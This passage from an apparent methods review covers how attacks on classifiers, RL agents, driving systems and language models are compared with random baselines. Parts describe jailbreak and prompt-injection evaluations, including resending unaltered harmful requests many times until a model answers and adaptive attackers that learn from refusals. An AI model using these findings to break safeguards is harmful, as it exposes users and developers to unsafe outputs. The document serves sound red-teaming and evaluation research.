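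The result carries over well to real classifiers, which are not linear. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that, to fool a linear classifier, random noise has to be larger than the smallest successful perturbation by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{d}$. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the proof to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries between classes are nearly flat. Both papers measure a perturbation by its overall length, whereas the example above limits each coordinate.

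Fawzi and colleagues also analyzed an attacker between random noise and the worst case. This attacker picks $m$ directions at random and then finds the smallest successful perturbation that combines them. The theory predicts that this perturbation will be $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as the smallest one overall. Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four image networks, averaging over 1,000 images for each, with $m$ as low as one hundredth of $d$. The average measured factor was never more than 10 percent above the prediction.

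For the ImageNet photographs in the experiments, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 400. Pure noise must be about 400 times as large as the smallest possible perturbation, while an attacker restricted to a random hundredth of the directions needs a perturbation about ten times as large as the smallest. The restricted attack would look excellent if a report compared it only with noise, which it beats by a factor of about 40, but it is still about ten times worse than the best attack.

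Kos and Song compared random noise with the fast gradient sign method on Pong, using frames of $42\times42$ pixels, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 42. Noise drawn between 0 and 0.02 hardly affected the agent, while noise between 0 and 0.05 severely damaged its play. The gradient attack, which they tested at 0.001 and 0.005, succeeded at much lower levels, and they describe it as orders of magnitude more effective than noise. The linear calculation predicts roughly this kind of gap for an attack that works at all, so the gap does not show that the attack was close to the best available.

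Their noise was also weaker than it could have been for its nominal size, because all its values were positive and few were near the maximum. This agent plays badly at sizes of 0.05 or above whatever the perturbation, so testing an attack there would reveal little about the attacker. Tests are more useful at sizes where noise does little harm.

### Random signs against gradients in teams of agents

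In some published experiments, the attack does not beat random noise. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) attacks teams of simulated agents that chase a prey. The method alters what an agent observes, lets the agent choose an action from the altered observation, and then alters that action, following gradients in both phases. The random baseline is an unusually close match because it uses the same two phases and the same budgets, with random signs in place of gradients.

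The table gives the average reward of one team of three agents when the attack hits all three. A lower reward means a more damaging attack.

| What the attacker alters | Random signs | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 180.58 | 189.20 |
| Actions | 190.99 | 179.34 |
| Both | 177.22 | 175.38 |

Without an attack, the team earned 194.66 on average. Perturbing the observations with random signs did more damage than the gradient attack, as it did in all 12 comparisons on ordinary teams. Results varied widely between episodes, so even though each average covers 2,500 episodes, many of the individual differences could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why all 12 went the same way. On teams trained with a defense, random signs did more damage in 10 of 15 comparisons.

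Each agent in this team observes 16 numbers, so on a linear score with equal weights, a gradient attack should have produced four times the typical shift of random signs. Guo and colleagues also measured how far each attack moved the agents' actions from their original choices. The gradient attack on observations typically moved them less than random signs did, although its loss function rewards large changes in action. The attack was evidently failing at its own objective, perhaps because it changed many values by less than the limit, while random signs changed every value by the full amount.

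The combined attack beat its random counterpart in 10 of 12 comparisons on ordinary teams, but often by a small margin. In the table, the team lost 19.28 points when both phases used gradients and 17.44 when both used random signs, so noise alone accounts for about nine tenths of the damage. The benefit of gradients seems to come from the attack on actions, where they beat random signs in 11 of 12 comparisons. Guo and colleagues did not report results for an obvious alternative, random signs on the observations followed by gradients on the actions.

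There are two main reasons an attacker might do no better than noise. The attacker may be faulty, as the small changes in action suggest here, or the target may be so fragile that any disturbance ruins it, leaving no room for even an excellent attacker to do better. The size of the damage from noise helps to tell these apart. In this team, random signs on the observations reduced the reward by only about 7 percent, which left plenty of room for a better attack. A third possibility, when there are very few inputs and many random tries, is that one of those tries is already the best attack.

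Andam and colleagues had a similar result with one of their own attacks. They used 22 cooperative tasks to test attackers that have little information. One of these, the Hadamard attack, cannot read the agents' observations. It adds a fixed pattern of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ to each agent's observation, with some entries left at zero. The patterns are orthogonal, which roughly means that they push the agents in unrelated directions. This is meant to stop the agents from coordinating by giving them conflicting views of the world.

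The Hadamard attack consistently beat the best random noise in the food-gathering and warehouse tasks, but did not clearly beat it in three of the six StarCraft battles. Part of the reason may be that two long random patterns of signs are already nearly orthogonal. In the battle with the longest observations, 285 numbers per agent, the cosine of the angle between two random patterns is typically about 0.06, where 0 means exactly orthogonal. In a food-gathering task with 15 numbers, it is about 0.26, so making the patterns exactly orthogonal changes more. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack also beat noise in warehouse tasks with up to 351 numbers per agent.

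Andam and colleagues had another attack, Misalign, that reads the observations. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then perturbs the observations to make the predictions fail. In two of the StarCraft battles, Misalign came close to doing as much damage as an attack with full access to the agents' policies. Much more damage was therefore possible than noise caused, so the Hadamard attack's poor result there can't be explained by targets so fragile that any noise would ruin them.

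### Random, motionless and ordinary opponents

An attacker that acts through its own behavior adds no noise, so it needs a different baseline. Gleave and colleagues compared their trained adversaries with an opponent that took random actions, a lifeless opponent that applied no force at its joints, and the ordinary opponents from the target's original training, which had learned to play the game properly.

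The random and motionless opponents test whether any strange behavior would confuse the targets, which had trained only against opponents that ran, kicked and blocked. In the blocking game described earlier, the random and motionless opponents each won less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the trained adversary and 47 percent for the ordinary blocker. The motionless blocker is an especially good comparison because the trained adversary also spends the game on the ground. Lying down does not stop the runner, so the adversary's particular postures and movements must matter.

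Measurements inside the target's network support this. Gleave and colleagues built a statistical model of the network's activity during games against an ordinary opponent, then used it to measure how unusual the activity was against other opponents. The activity was most unusual against the trained adversary, but only slightly less unusual against the random opponent. The random opponent therefore put the target in an almost equally unfamiliar situation, yet it hardly ever won.

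In a penalty shootout, the adversary plays the goalkeeper, and the random and motionless goalkeepers won 30 to 50 percent of the time. The goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, so these figures mostly measure how often the kicker misses on its own. If a trained goalkeeper won 60 percent of shootouts, it would have added only 10 to 30 percentage points to the baseline, though a reader who didn't know the baseline might credit it with all 60.

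In sumo between humanoid robots, a robot loses if it falls first. Opponents that moved at random or applied no force won less than 1 percent of these matches. Gleave and colleagues take the low win rates in this game and the blocking game as evidence that most targets cope with strange behavior that was not optimized to beat them. The sumo result is weak evidence for this, because these opponents can hardly stay on their feet and would lose to almost any target. A robot that held a stable position and otherwise did nothing would have been a better test.

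The trained sumo adversary came close to that description. It learned to kneel in a stable position at the center of the ring. One target fell over in 88 percent of matches while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62 and 45 percent of matches against the other two targets, less than ordinary opponents won against them. It beat the random baseline by a large margin each time, but a researcher looking for weaknesses in those two targets would have learned more from an ordinary opponent.

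The adversaries were also weaker in sumo between four-legged robots, where the target observes 15 numbers describing the opponent's joints, compared with 24 for the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues had expected this because they thought an attacker would be more effective when it controlled more of what the target observes. The square roots of 15 and 24 are 3.9 and 4.9, so the linear calculation predicts only a modest difference. Four-legged robots are also harder to topple, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

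A win over all three opponents does not show how the adversary wins. The masking test described earlier rules out the possibility that the trained blocker was simply a better obstacle. When the runner received a fixed, typical starting position in place of the blocker's real one, it won 99 percent of games. Against the ordinary blocker, the same masking raised the blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 percent, because an ordinary blocker does get in the way and the runner could not tell where it was.

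### Fixed rules as a stronger baseline

Even a convincing win over random choice may not show that training helped the attacker. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker for image classifiers that receives only the classifier's final label. The attack starts from an image that the classifier already assigns the wrong label the attacker wants. It then restores as many values as possible to those of the original image while keeping that label. At each stage, a small neural network picks one of seven ways to decide which values to restore next and how many.

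They compared this network with several replacements, keeping everything else in the attack the same. Each version attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 2,000 queries per image. Success meant that at most 1 percent of an image's values remained changed.

| What makes the choice | Success rate | $p$-value against the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 59% | |
| One fixed rule throughout | 57% | 0.85 |
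| A fixed schedule of rules | 50% | 0.11 |
| Uniform random choice | 46% | 0.003 |
| Network with training switched off | 21% | below $10^{-15}$ |

The $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. The trained network clearly beat random choice, but it did not clearly beat a single fixed rule that starts with the groups of values that had most often passed earlier restoration tests. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim accordingly.

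The untrained network was a much weaker baseline than random choice. A network with random weights may choose one option more often than the others, and that option may be bad. When Zhou and colleagues tried five untrained networks, the median number of changed values left in an image averaged 217.5 across the five, but the best network reached 29, close to the trained network's 24.5. A researcher who compared the trained network only with an untrained one would have greatly overestimated what training added.

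The network did learn something. Training on 40 images reduced the median number of changed values from 165 to 23 on 20 other images. When Zhou and colleagues hid the attack's progress from the network, its success rate dropped from 59 to 44 percent, so it was using that information. But using the single best of the seven options every time would have done about as well on this test.

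## Making the comparison fair: equal tries, equal budgets and enough runs

Zhou and colleagues allowed every version of their attack up to 2,000 queries per image. If they had allowed only 200 for the version that chose at random, the trained network's lead would have been larger, and it would have been impossible to tell how much of it came from training. Published success rates for attacks on language models are often based on different numbers of tries, because many researchers count an attack as successful if any one of several tries works.

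### Success over repeated tries

Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability $p$ on each try and the tries are independent. It fails once with probability $1-p$ and fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in }k\text{ tries})=1-(1-p)^k.$$

An attacker with a 2 percent chance of success per try has a $1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. An attacker that succeeds 30 percent of the time needs only six tries to reach 88 percent, but it looks weaker if it gets only one try.

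Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on the same model. The new attack, which samples answers under many different settings of the target, had a reported success rate of 89 percent. The established method, which optimizes text added to the prompt, had a reported rate of 31 percent. But the new attack was scored on the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each request, and the established method on a single answer. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates do not show which attack is better. The established method produces 500 versions of each prompt, and testing 392 of them would have made the comparison much fairer.

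*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts a request as broken only if all $k$ tries succeed. This has probability $p^k$. Over ten tries, an attack that works 90 percent of the time scores 35 percent on this measure and almost 100 percent on the usual one. The stricter score measures reliability, while the usual one fits an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

### Test cases of unequal difficulty

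The formula holds for a single test case. Researchers usually report an average over many cases, and putting that average into the formula gives too high a result if some cases are harder than others. Suppose half the cases have a 4 percent chance of success per try and the other half never succeed. The average is still 2 percent per try, for which the formula gives 87 percent over 100 tries. But the first half actually reach 98 percent and the second half stay at zero, so the true average is 49 percent. Any variation in difficulty makes the formula's result too high to some degree, because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises, so easy cases raise the average less than hard cases lower it.

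The effect is large in tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a US government center that tests AI, reports results for a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent on five malicious tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that later model, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Anthropic has since replaced all three models.

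| Target | One try | Number of tries | Measured success | Formula applied to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

Unequal difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because the formula would also overestimate the attacker's success if the tries were very similar.

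Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the differences directly. They give each request its own chance of success and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $k$, the share of requests still unbroken is then approximately

$$C\,k^{-\alpha},$$

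where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the shape of the distribution, and $\alpha$ is small when many requests have a chance close to zero. If $\alpha=0.4$, ten times as many tries leave about 40 percent as many requests unbroken. If every request had a 2 percent chance instead, going from 100 to 1,000 tries would cut the unbroken share from 13 percent to less than two in a billion.

Estimating each request's chance separately and then applying the formula leads to the opposite error, an underestimate of the success rate. A request that never succeeded in 100 tries gets an estimate of zero, so it counts as unbreakable however many tries are made. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, this method predicted 63 percent success at 1,000 tries and the Beta model predicted 74 percent, while the measured figure was 75 percent. Over twelve combinations of attacker, target and judge, the average error was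 12.0 percentage points for the separate estimates and 1.7 for the Beta model.

### Resampling as the random baseline

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and give a harmful answer to the same request the next time. An attacker with no skill can exploit this by resending the request. This is called resampling, and it is the natural random baseline for a language model. A somewhat stronger version also makes small random changes to the text each time.

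Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 attack methods and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times with the randomness set high. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The original comparison's baseline, a single try with each unaltered request, gave 31 percent. The best of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 88 percent on this model, and most of the others were below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference between resampling and the best method means little.

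Some of the successes in this comparison were not due to the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten of the requests, all about politics, and concluded that answering would clearly break the relevant policy in only one case. A model may properly answer a harmless request, and every attacker, including the baseline, then gets a success.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test with 50 requests on a small Llama 2 model. None of the unaltered requests succeeded on a single try, but 50 percent succeeded at least once in 100 tries. An informal manual check put that second figure at about 42 percent. Eight published attack methods reached at most 30 percent on the same model, though none drew more than 25 answers per request. Repetition also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. With a judge that only looked for refusal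 phrases, resampling scored 100 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend running the unaltered requests as two baselines, one with a single try and one with as many tries as the attack gets. The gain from the first baseline to the second comes from extra tries, and any further gain from the attack comes from changing the prompt.

The target's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, should match too. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the single-try success rate stayed near 20 percent at all but the highest temperatures, while success over 49 tries rose with temperature. This is possible because an average of 20 percent can arise in different ways. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate after 49 tries is still 20 percent. If every request has a 20 percent chance on each try, nearly all of them succeed at least once in 49 tries. Raising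 the temperature moved the model partway from the first case toward the second.

At the other extreme, repeated tries may hardly differ. In one experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), an attack sent the same text 100 times to a target with its temperature at zero, so the answers differed only because of small irregularities in the computation. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of tries. A value near 1 means that the tries were different, and in the paper's main experiments the value was between 0.97 and 1.00.

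Feng and colleagues compared random changes to a request's text with two trained attackers, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1. The table shows the results for 159 requests to GPT-4.1-mini.

| Attacker | Success over 200 tries | Success over 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the text | 83.3% | 92.6% |
| ADV-LLM | 66.9% | 75.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 98.8% | nearly 100% |

Against one target, ADV-LLM did better than random changes on a single try but had fallen behind by the 15th. Against a close relative of the Llama model it was trained on, it stayed ahead even at 1,000 tries, with a success rate of 100 percent compared with 97.6 percent for random changes. A random baseline on one target is therefore a poor guide to how an attacker will compare with chance on another.

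At 1,000 tries, Jailbreak-R1 led GPT-4.1-mini's random baseline by only about 7 points because both were close to the maximum. The number of tries needed for the same result shows the difference better. Jailbreak-R1 reached 83.7 percent in 20 tries, about what random changes achieved in 200.

### Attackers that learn from earlier tries

Some attackers use each failure to plan the next attempt, so their tries are not independent. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, an ICML paper, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) studied such attackers with a benchmark of 21 tasks. In one task, the target recommends whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes a rebuttal to the reviews to try to force an acceptance. The attacker is a language model that has up to 15 rounds and sees the target's earlier replies. The target starts afresh each round.

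Three models played both attacker and target in 945 contests. Attackers succeeded in the first round 0 to 1 percent of the time, depending on the target. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded 7.9 to 16.8 percent of the time according to the full paper, or 8.3 to 19.0 percent according to the conference abstract by Jain and colleagues. A benchmark that stopped after one round would have made all three targets look almost perfectly secure.

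The increase is only weak evidence that the attackers learned anything, because a constant chance of 0.6 to 1.2 percent per round would produce similar totals. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three of the tasks, in which the attacker had 15 tries but could not see its earlier attempts or the replies. It won none of 36 contests, compared with 13 of 36 for the attacker with memory. On these tasks, using the replies mattered far more than having extra tries.

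The target's memory also mattered. In another set of contests, the attacker won 31 of 54 when the target started afresh each round and 17 of 54 when the target remembered the conversation. Comparing two attackers is therefore unfair if only one faced a target with a memory, even if both had the same number of tries.

### Which budget to equalize

A comparison can be unfair even when both attacks get the same number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. One puts each request into a fixed template, and the other repeatedly rewrites the request. At first, the template attack got one answer per request and succeeded 32 percent of the time, while the rewriting attack got up to 25 answers and succeeded 64 percent of the time. When both got five answers, the template attack succeeded 66 percent of the time and the rewriting attack succeeded 16 percent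 of the time.

The second comparison is closer to equal, but the rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five, which may have hurt it more than getting fewer answers. It still used more computation per answer, because it called a model to rewrite and check its prompts.

The right budget depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| What both sides get equally | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
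|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | How much can an attacker achieve before a limit on requests stops it? | Computation between queries |
| Simulator steps | Which method makes better use of simulated experience? | The cost of updating the attacker |
| Wall-clock time | Which method finds more failures by tomorrow on this hardware? | How the result would change on other hardware |
| Total cost, including training | Is it worth training an attacker at all? | The value of reusing the attacker later |

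Counting episodes is a poor substitute for counting simulator steps. If a successful attack ends an episode after 100 steps and a failed one lets it run for 1,000, two attackers given the same number of episodes may use very different amounts of simulation. This matters in simulated driving tests, where researchers have repeated comparisons of learned attackers with random testing. Comparing by wall-clock time tends to favor random search, because its tries can all run at once, while a learning attacker has to wait for results.

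Counting the queries used for training can reverse a comparison. Suppose an attacker trains on 100,000 queries and then succeeds on 30 percent of its tries, while random search succeeds on 2 percent. Random search would find 2,000 successes with the queries used for training. The trained attacker catches up after about 7,100 further queries, so it is the better choice only if the total budget exceeds about 107,100 queries.

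Jain and colleagues report that three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone. But the three also had three times as many contests. To show that variety helped, the comparison would need to give the best single attacker the same number of contests as the three combined.

### How many trials and training runs

Small differences between success rates need many trials. Let the two true rates be $p_1$ and $p_2$. For a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, known as 80 percent power, the number of independent trials per side is about

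$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the power. To tell 5 percent from 8 percent,

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times(0.0475+0.0736)}{0.03^2}\approx 1{,}060.$$

With 50 requests per side, as in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a researcher could reliably distinguish a rate of 5 percent only from a rate of about 24 percent or more. Sending the same 50 requests 20 times each would not fix this, because repeated tries on one request are not independent samples of all possible requests.

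Jain and colleagues ran five contests for most combinations of task, attacker and target. Zero successes in five contests is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43 percent. The overall rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were 7.9 and 9.5 percent, from 315 contests each. If those were the true rates, detecting the difference reliably would take about 5,000 contests per model.

A result of zero successes also needs a minimum number of trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if the true success rate is 1 percent, it takes 299 trials to bring the chance of seeing no successes below 5 percent. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it takes about 3,000.

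Kaur adds that an attacker's success rate against unsafe models does not by itself determine how strongly a failure suggests that a model is safe. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. If it succeeds against 90 percent of both, a failure is no evidence of safety.

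Trained attackers add another source of chance. Training usually starts from random parameters, and a different random seed can produce a much better or worse attacker. Running more episodes gives a more exact score for one attacker but no information about what the next training run would produce. If success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and a researcher trains $m$ attackers and tests each for $n$ episodes, the standard error of the average success rate is roughly

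$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{p(1-p)}{mn}}.$$

The table shows three ways to use 5,000 test episodes, assuming an average success rate $p$ of 50 percent and a $\sigma$ of 15 percentage points.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 15 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 6.7 points |
| 50 | 100 | 2.2 points |

A researcher who treated the 5,000 episodes as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.7 points in all three cases. If the claim is about a training method rather than one finished model, the evaluation also needs several independently trained targets, because testing several attackers against a single target cannot show how robust the next target from the same method would be.

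A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. With 100,000 independent trials per side, a success rate of 5.3 percent is significantly higher than one of 5.0 percent, but few developers would pay to train an attacker for that gain. Researchers should therefore report the size of the difference with its confidence interval and, where possible, how many random tries match one try by the trained attacker.

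## Learned attackers that were compared again with random testing

A comparison with equal budgets is still unfair if the researchers record failures differently for the two sides. This happened with MORLOT, a learned attacker for self-driving software that Ul Haq, Shin and Briand presented in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022). They gave MORLOT and random search the same actions and the same four-hour budget, ran each ten times on three roads, and found MORLOT significantly better on all three. Another group later repeated the experiment with a corrected baseline, and the advantage disappeared.

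### The original MORLOT experiment

The target was TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car using camera and laser readings. At the time, it ranked highest among the publicly available systems on the leaderboard of CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The car had to drive along a straight road, turn left or turn right, with another vehicle ahead of it and a pedestrian nearby. At each simulation step, the attacker chose one of 17 small actions, such as raising the other vehicle's throttle by 0.1, changing the pedestrian's speed or thickening the fog. It tried to make the car break any of six requirements: stay in its lane, avoid other vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects, arrive on time and obey traffic lights.

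MORLOT uses Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that keeps a table of estimates. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, the method updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets how far one update moves the entry. MORLOT keeps a separate table for each requirement. For most requirements, the reward grows as the car gets closer to a violation and is 1,000,000 when the violation occurs. At each step, MORLOT uses the table for whichever requirement not yet violated had the highest reward one step earlier, assuming that this one is closest to being violated.

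The largest difference was in collisions with the other vehicle. MORLOT caused at least one collision in all ten runs on the straight road, all ten on the left turn and two of ten on the right turn. Random search and two evolutionary search methods each caused none in 30 runs. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the other vehicle well enough to cause a crash.

### The setting that hid collisions

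In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment with the published code. They found an initially undocumented setting that controls how the program detects violations. It must be on for MORLOT and off for random search, but it was on by default.

With the setting on, the program evaluates random search only by the distances between objects and ignores the simulator's collision sensors. It measures each distance between the centers of the objects' collision boxes, so when two cars touch, the distance can still be above zero and the program counts no collision. MORLOT did not have this problem because its code sets the distance to the violation threshold whenever a sensor registers a collision.

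The table gives the average number of violations per four-hour run, over 20 runs for each entry.

| Route | MORLOT | Random search, corrected setting | Random search, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT looks three to five times as effective as the default baseline, but it is never more than 7 percent ahead of the corrected one. The number of different requirements it broke did not differ significantly from the corrected baseline's on any route.

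The kinds of violation recorded support this explanation. With the default setting, random search recorded no collisions with the other vehicle in 60 runs. With the corrected setting, it averaged 1.50, 9.20 and 0.45 such collisions per run on the three routes, while MORLOT averaged 1.40, 9.60 and 0.60. The number of late arrivals, which the program can detect without collision sensors, hardly changed between the two settings.

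The replication reproduced the original paper's results for MORLOT and the default baseline, so Ul Haq and colleagues probably ran random search with the wrong setting. Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun the two evolutionary methods, but those methods' 60 runs without a vehicle collision suggest the same error. A baseline score of exactly zero is reason for suspicion, and replaying one of MORLOT's collisions through the baseline's code would have exposed the problem in a few minutes.

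### Why MORLOT had not learned

The original paper describes a simplified state that divides the road into a 10-by-10 grid and rounds speeds to one decimal place. Giamattei and colleagues found that the code instead represents the state as a text string joining the unrounded values of 19 variables, so two moments count as the same state only if all 19 values match. MORLOT's table grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, which means that states rarely repeated.

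A table entry is useful only if the attacker returns to the state it describes. A collision updates only the entry for the state just before it. That value can reach earlier entries only when the attacker passes through the same states again, and it moves back one step at a time.

Coarser rounding might not have been enough. Even if each of the 19 variables could take only two values, there would be $2^{19}=524{,}288$ possible states. Ul Haq and colleagues report that a simulation takes five minutes on average and has a maximum of 2,500 steps, so a four-hour run has about 120,000 steps at most. Many of the possible states would never occur in practice, but most real variables also need more than two values.

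The rewards were another problem. MORLOT usually broke the easy requirements first and then tried to cause collisions with fixed objects, such as traffic signs. The reward for approaching these objects was often high, but neither study recorded a collision with one, so MORLOT spent the rest of its time on them without success. The reward for making the car arrive late started at its maximum and fell as the car drove, almost regardless of what the attacker did. The reward for traffic-light violations was zero until a violation occurred, and violations were rare.

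To separate the effect of the Q-table from that of competing rewards, Giamattei and colleagues gave Q-learning a single goal, collisions with the other vehicle. It still did no better than random search on any route, so the table alone was apparently enough to prevent learning.

### The repaired attacker

They then replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the 19 numbers. Because similar states produce similar estimates, the attacker can apply its experience to new states that resemble ones it has visited. With the same goal and reward, it caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight road and the right turn, but significantly fewer on the left turn.

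Random search averaged about eleven collisions per run on the left turn, mainly because of the road layout. An obstacle stands at the start of the curve, directly ahead of the other vehicle. Only 4 of the 17 actions affect that vehicle's movement, and random steering left and right tends to cancel out. The vehicle therefore drives almost straight into the obstacle and stops partly in the target's lane, where the target hits it. The deep Q-network learned to steer the vehicle closer to the target, which raised the distance-based part of the reward but led to fewer collisions.

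It may seem odd that the attacker pursued a distance reward of at most about 100 per step when a collision was worth 1,000,000. Giamattei and colleagues point out that the distance reward arrives at every step, while collisions are rare. Discounting probably made this worse. They set $\gamma$ to 0.9, so a collision 100 steps in the future has a present value of only

$$1{,}000{,}000\times0.9^{100}\approx 27.$$

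In the replication, MORLOT's average reward for closeness to the other vehicle was 12.1 per step. A steady reward of that size has a present value of $12.1/(1-0.9)=121$. By this rough calculation, a collision is worth more than staying close only if it is at most 85 steps away.

Giamattei and colleagues also tested the deep Q-network on two other requirements. It made the target leave its lane about as often as random search, with no significant difference on any route. It caused significantly fewer collisions with pedestrians than random search on the straight road and the right turn, and more on the left turn, though the left-turn difference was just short of significance. Across all nine combinations of requirement and route, the deep Q-network was significantly better than random search in two and significantly worse in three. This is a weaker result than the abstract's description of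 a new agent that "outperforms random search."

The deep Q-network generally did better where random search found few violations. Giamattei and colleagues argue that testers most need help in these cases. But testers do not know in advance which cases are hard for random search, so they would have to run it anyway.

### Five fuzzing methods on equal time and equal tests

MORLOT and random search both had four hours, and simulation took up most of that time. When tests are cheap, an attacker's own computation can take longer than the tests themselves. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, provide the figures to see how much this matters. Fuzzing is the automated generation of large numbers of test cases, often by making small changes to earlier ones. The study compared five fuzzing methods with random testing on three tasks:

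- MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill.
- BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot walks over rough ground.
- Driving in CARLA, with a different driving agent from the one in the MORLOT experiments.

MDPFuzz favors starting conditions in which a small change has a large effect on the target's reward. QDFuzz searches for failures that differ from one another. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz favor unfamiliar situations, and G-Model trains a generative model to produce unusual test cases. Each method ran five times per task, for 12 hours each time. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained agent completed the same test case.

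The first table shows the average number of crashes, with the number of tests in parentheses.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (626,885) | 8,026 (444,764) | 157 (2,377) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (446,376) | 11,945 (359,301) | 291 (1,909) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (453,012) | 7,330 (131,919) | 195 (2,175) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (247,001) | 1,050 (100,906) | 188 (2,380) |
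| CureFuzz | 1,045 (86,480) | 1,000 (87,379) | 140 (2,217) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (86,868) | 97 (7,413) | 77 (2,067) |

The second table shows crashes per 100 tests.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.91 | 1.81 | 6.61 |
| MDPFuzz | 1.31 | 3.32 | 15.19 |
| QDFuzz | 1.20 | 5.56 | 9.02 |
| G-Model | 0.49 | 1.04 | 7.92 |
| CureFuzz | 1.21 | 1.14 | 6.33 |
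| SeqDivFuzz | 1.21 | 1.32 | 3.81 |

Random testing ranks second on both MountainCar and BipedalWalker when all methods get the same amount of time, but fifth on MountainCar and third on BipedalWalker when they are ranked by crashes per test. A method that chooses better tests can still find fewer crashes in the same time if it takes too long to choose them. On BipedalWalker, each QDFuzz test was about 3.1 times as likely to find a crash as a random test, but random testing ran 3.4 times as many tests and found more crashes overall.

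In CARLA, random testing comes fourth by either measure. Each simulation takes so long that the time spent choosing a test hardly matters, and every method ran about 1,900 to 2,400 tests. Choosing better tests is more valuable there, but the results are also less certain. QDFuzz's crash count varied so much between its five runs that its lead of 38 crashes over random testing could easily be due to chance.

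CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also stopped early on the two simpler tasks because they discarded starting cases until none were left. On MountainCar, both finished within four hours. Stopping early lowered their totals, but at its average rate random testing would have found about 1,900 crashes in four hours, while each of them found fewer than 1,050.

On BipedalWalker, G-Model, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz did worse than random testing even per test. Finding fewer crashes might be reasonable for a method that looks for variety, so Kang and colleagues also grouped the crashes by how the robot moved. Random testing's crashes fell into 15.8 groups on average, while those from each of the three fuzzers fell into 2. SeqDivFuzz did find crashes from a wider range of starting conditions, with 8 groups compared with 2 for random testing.

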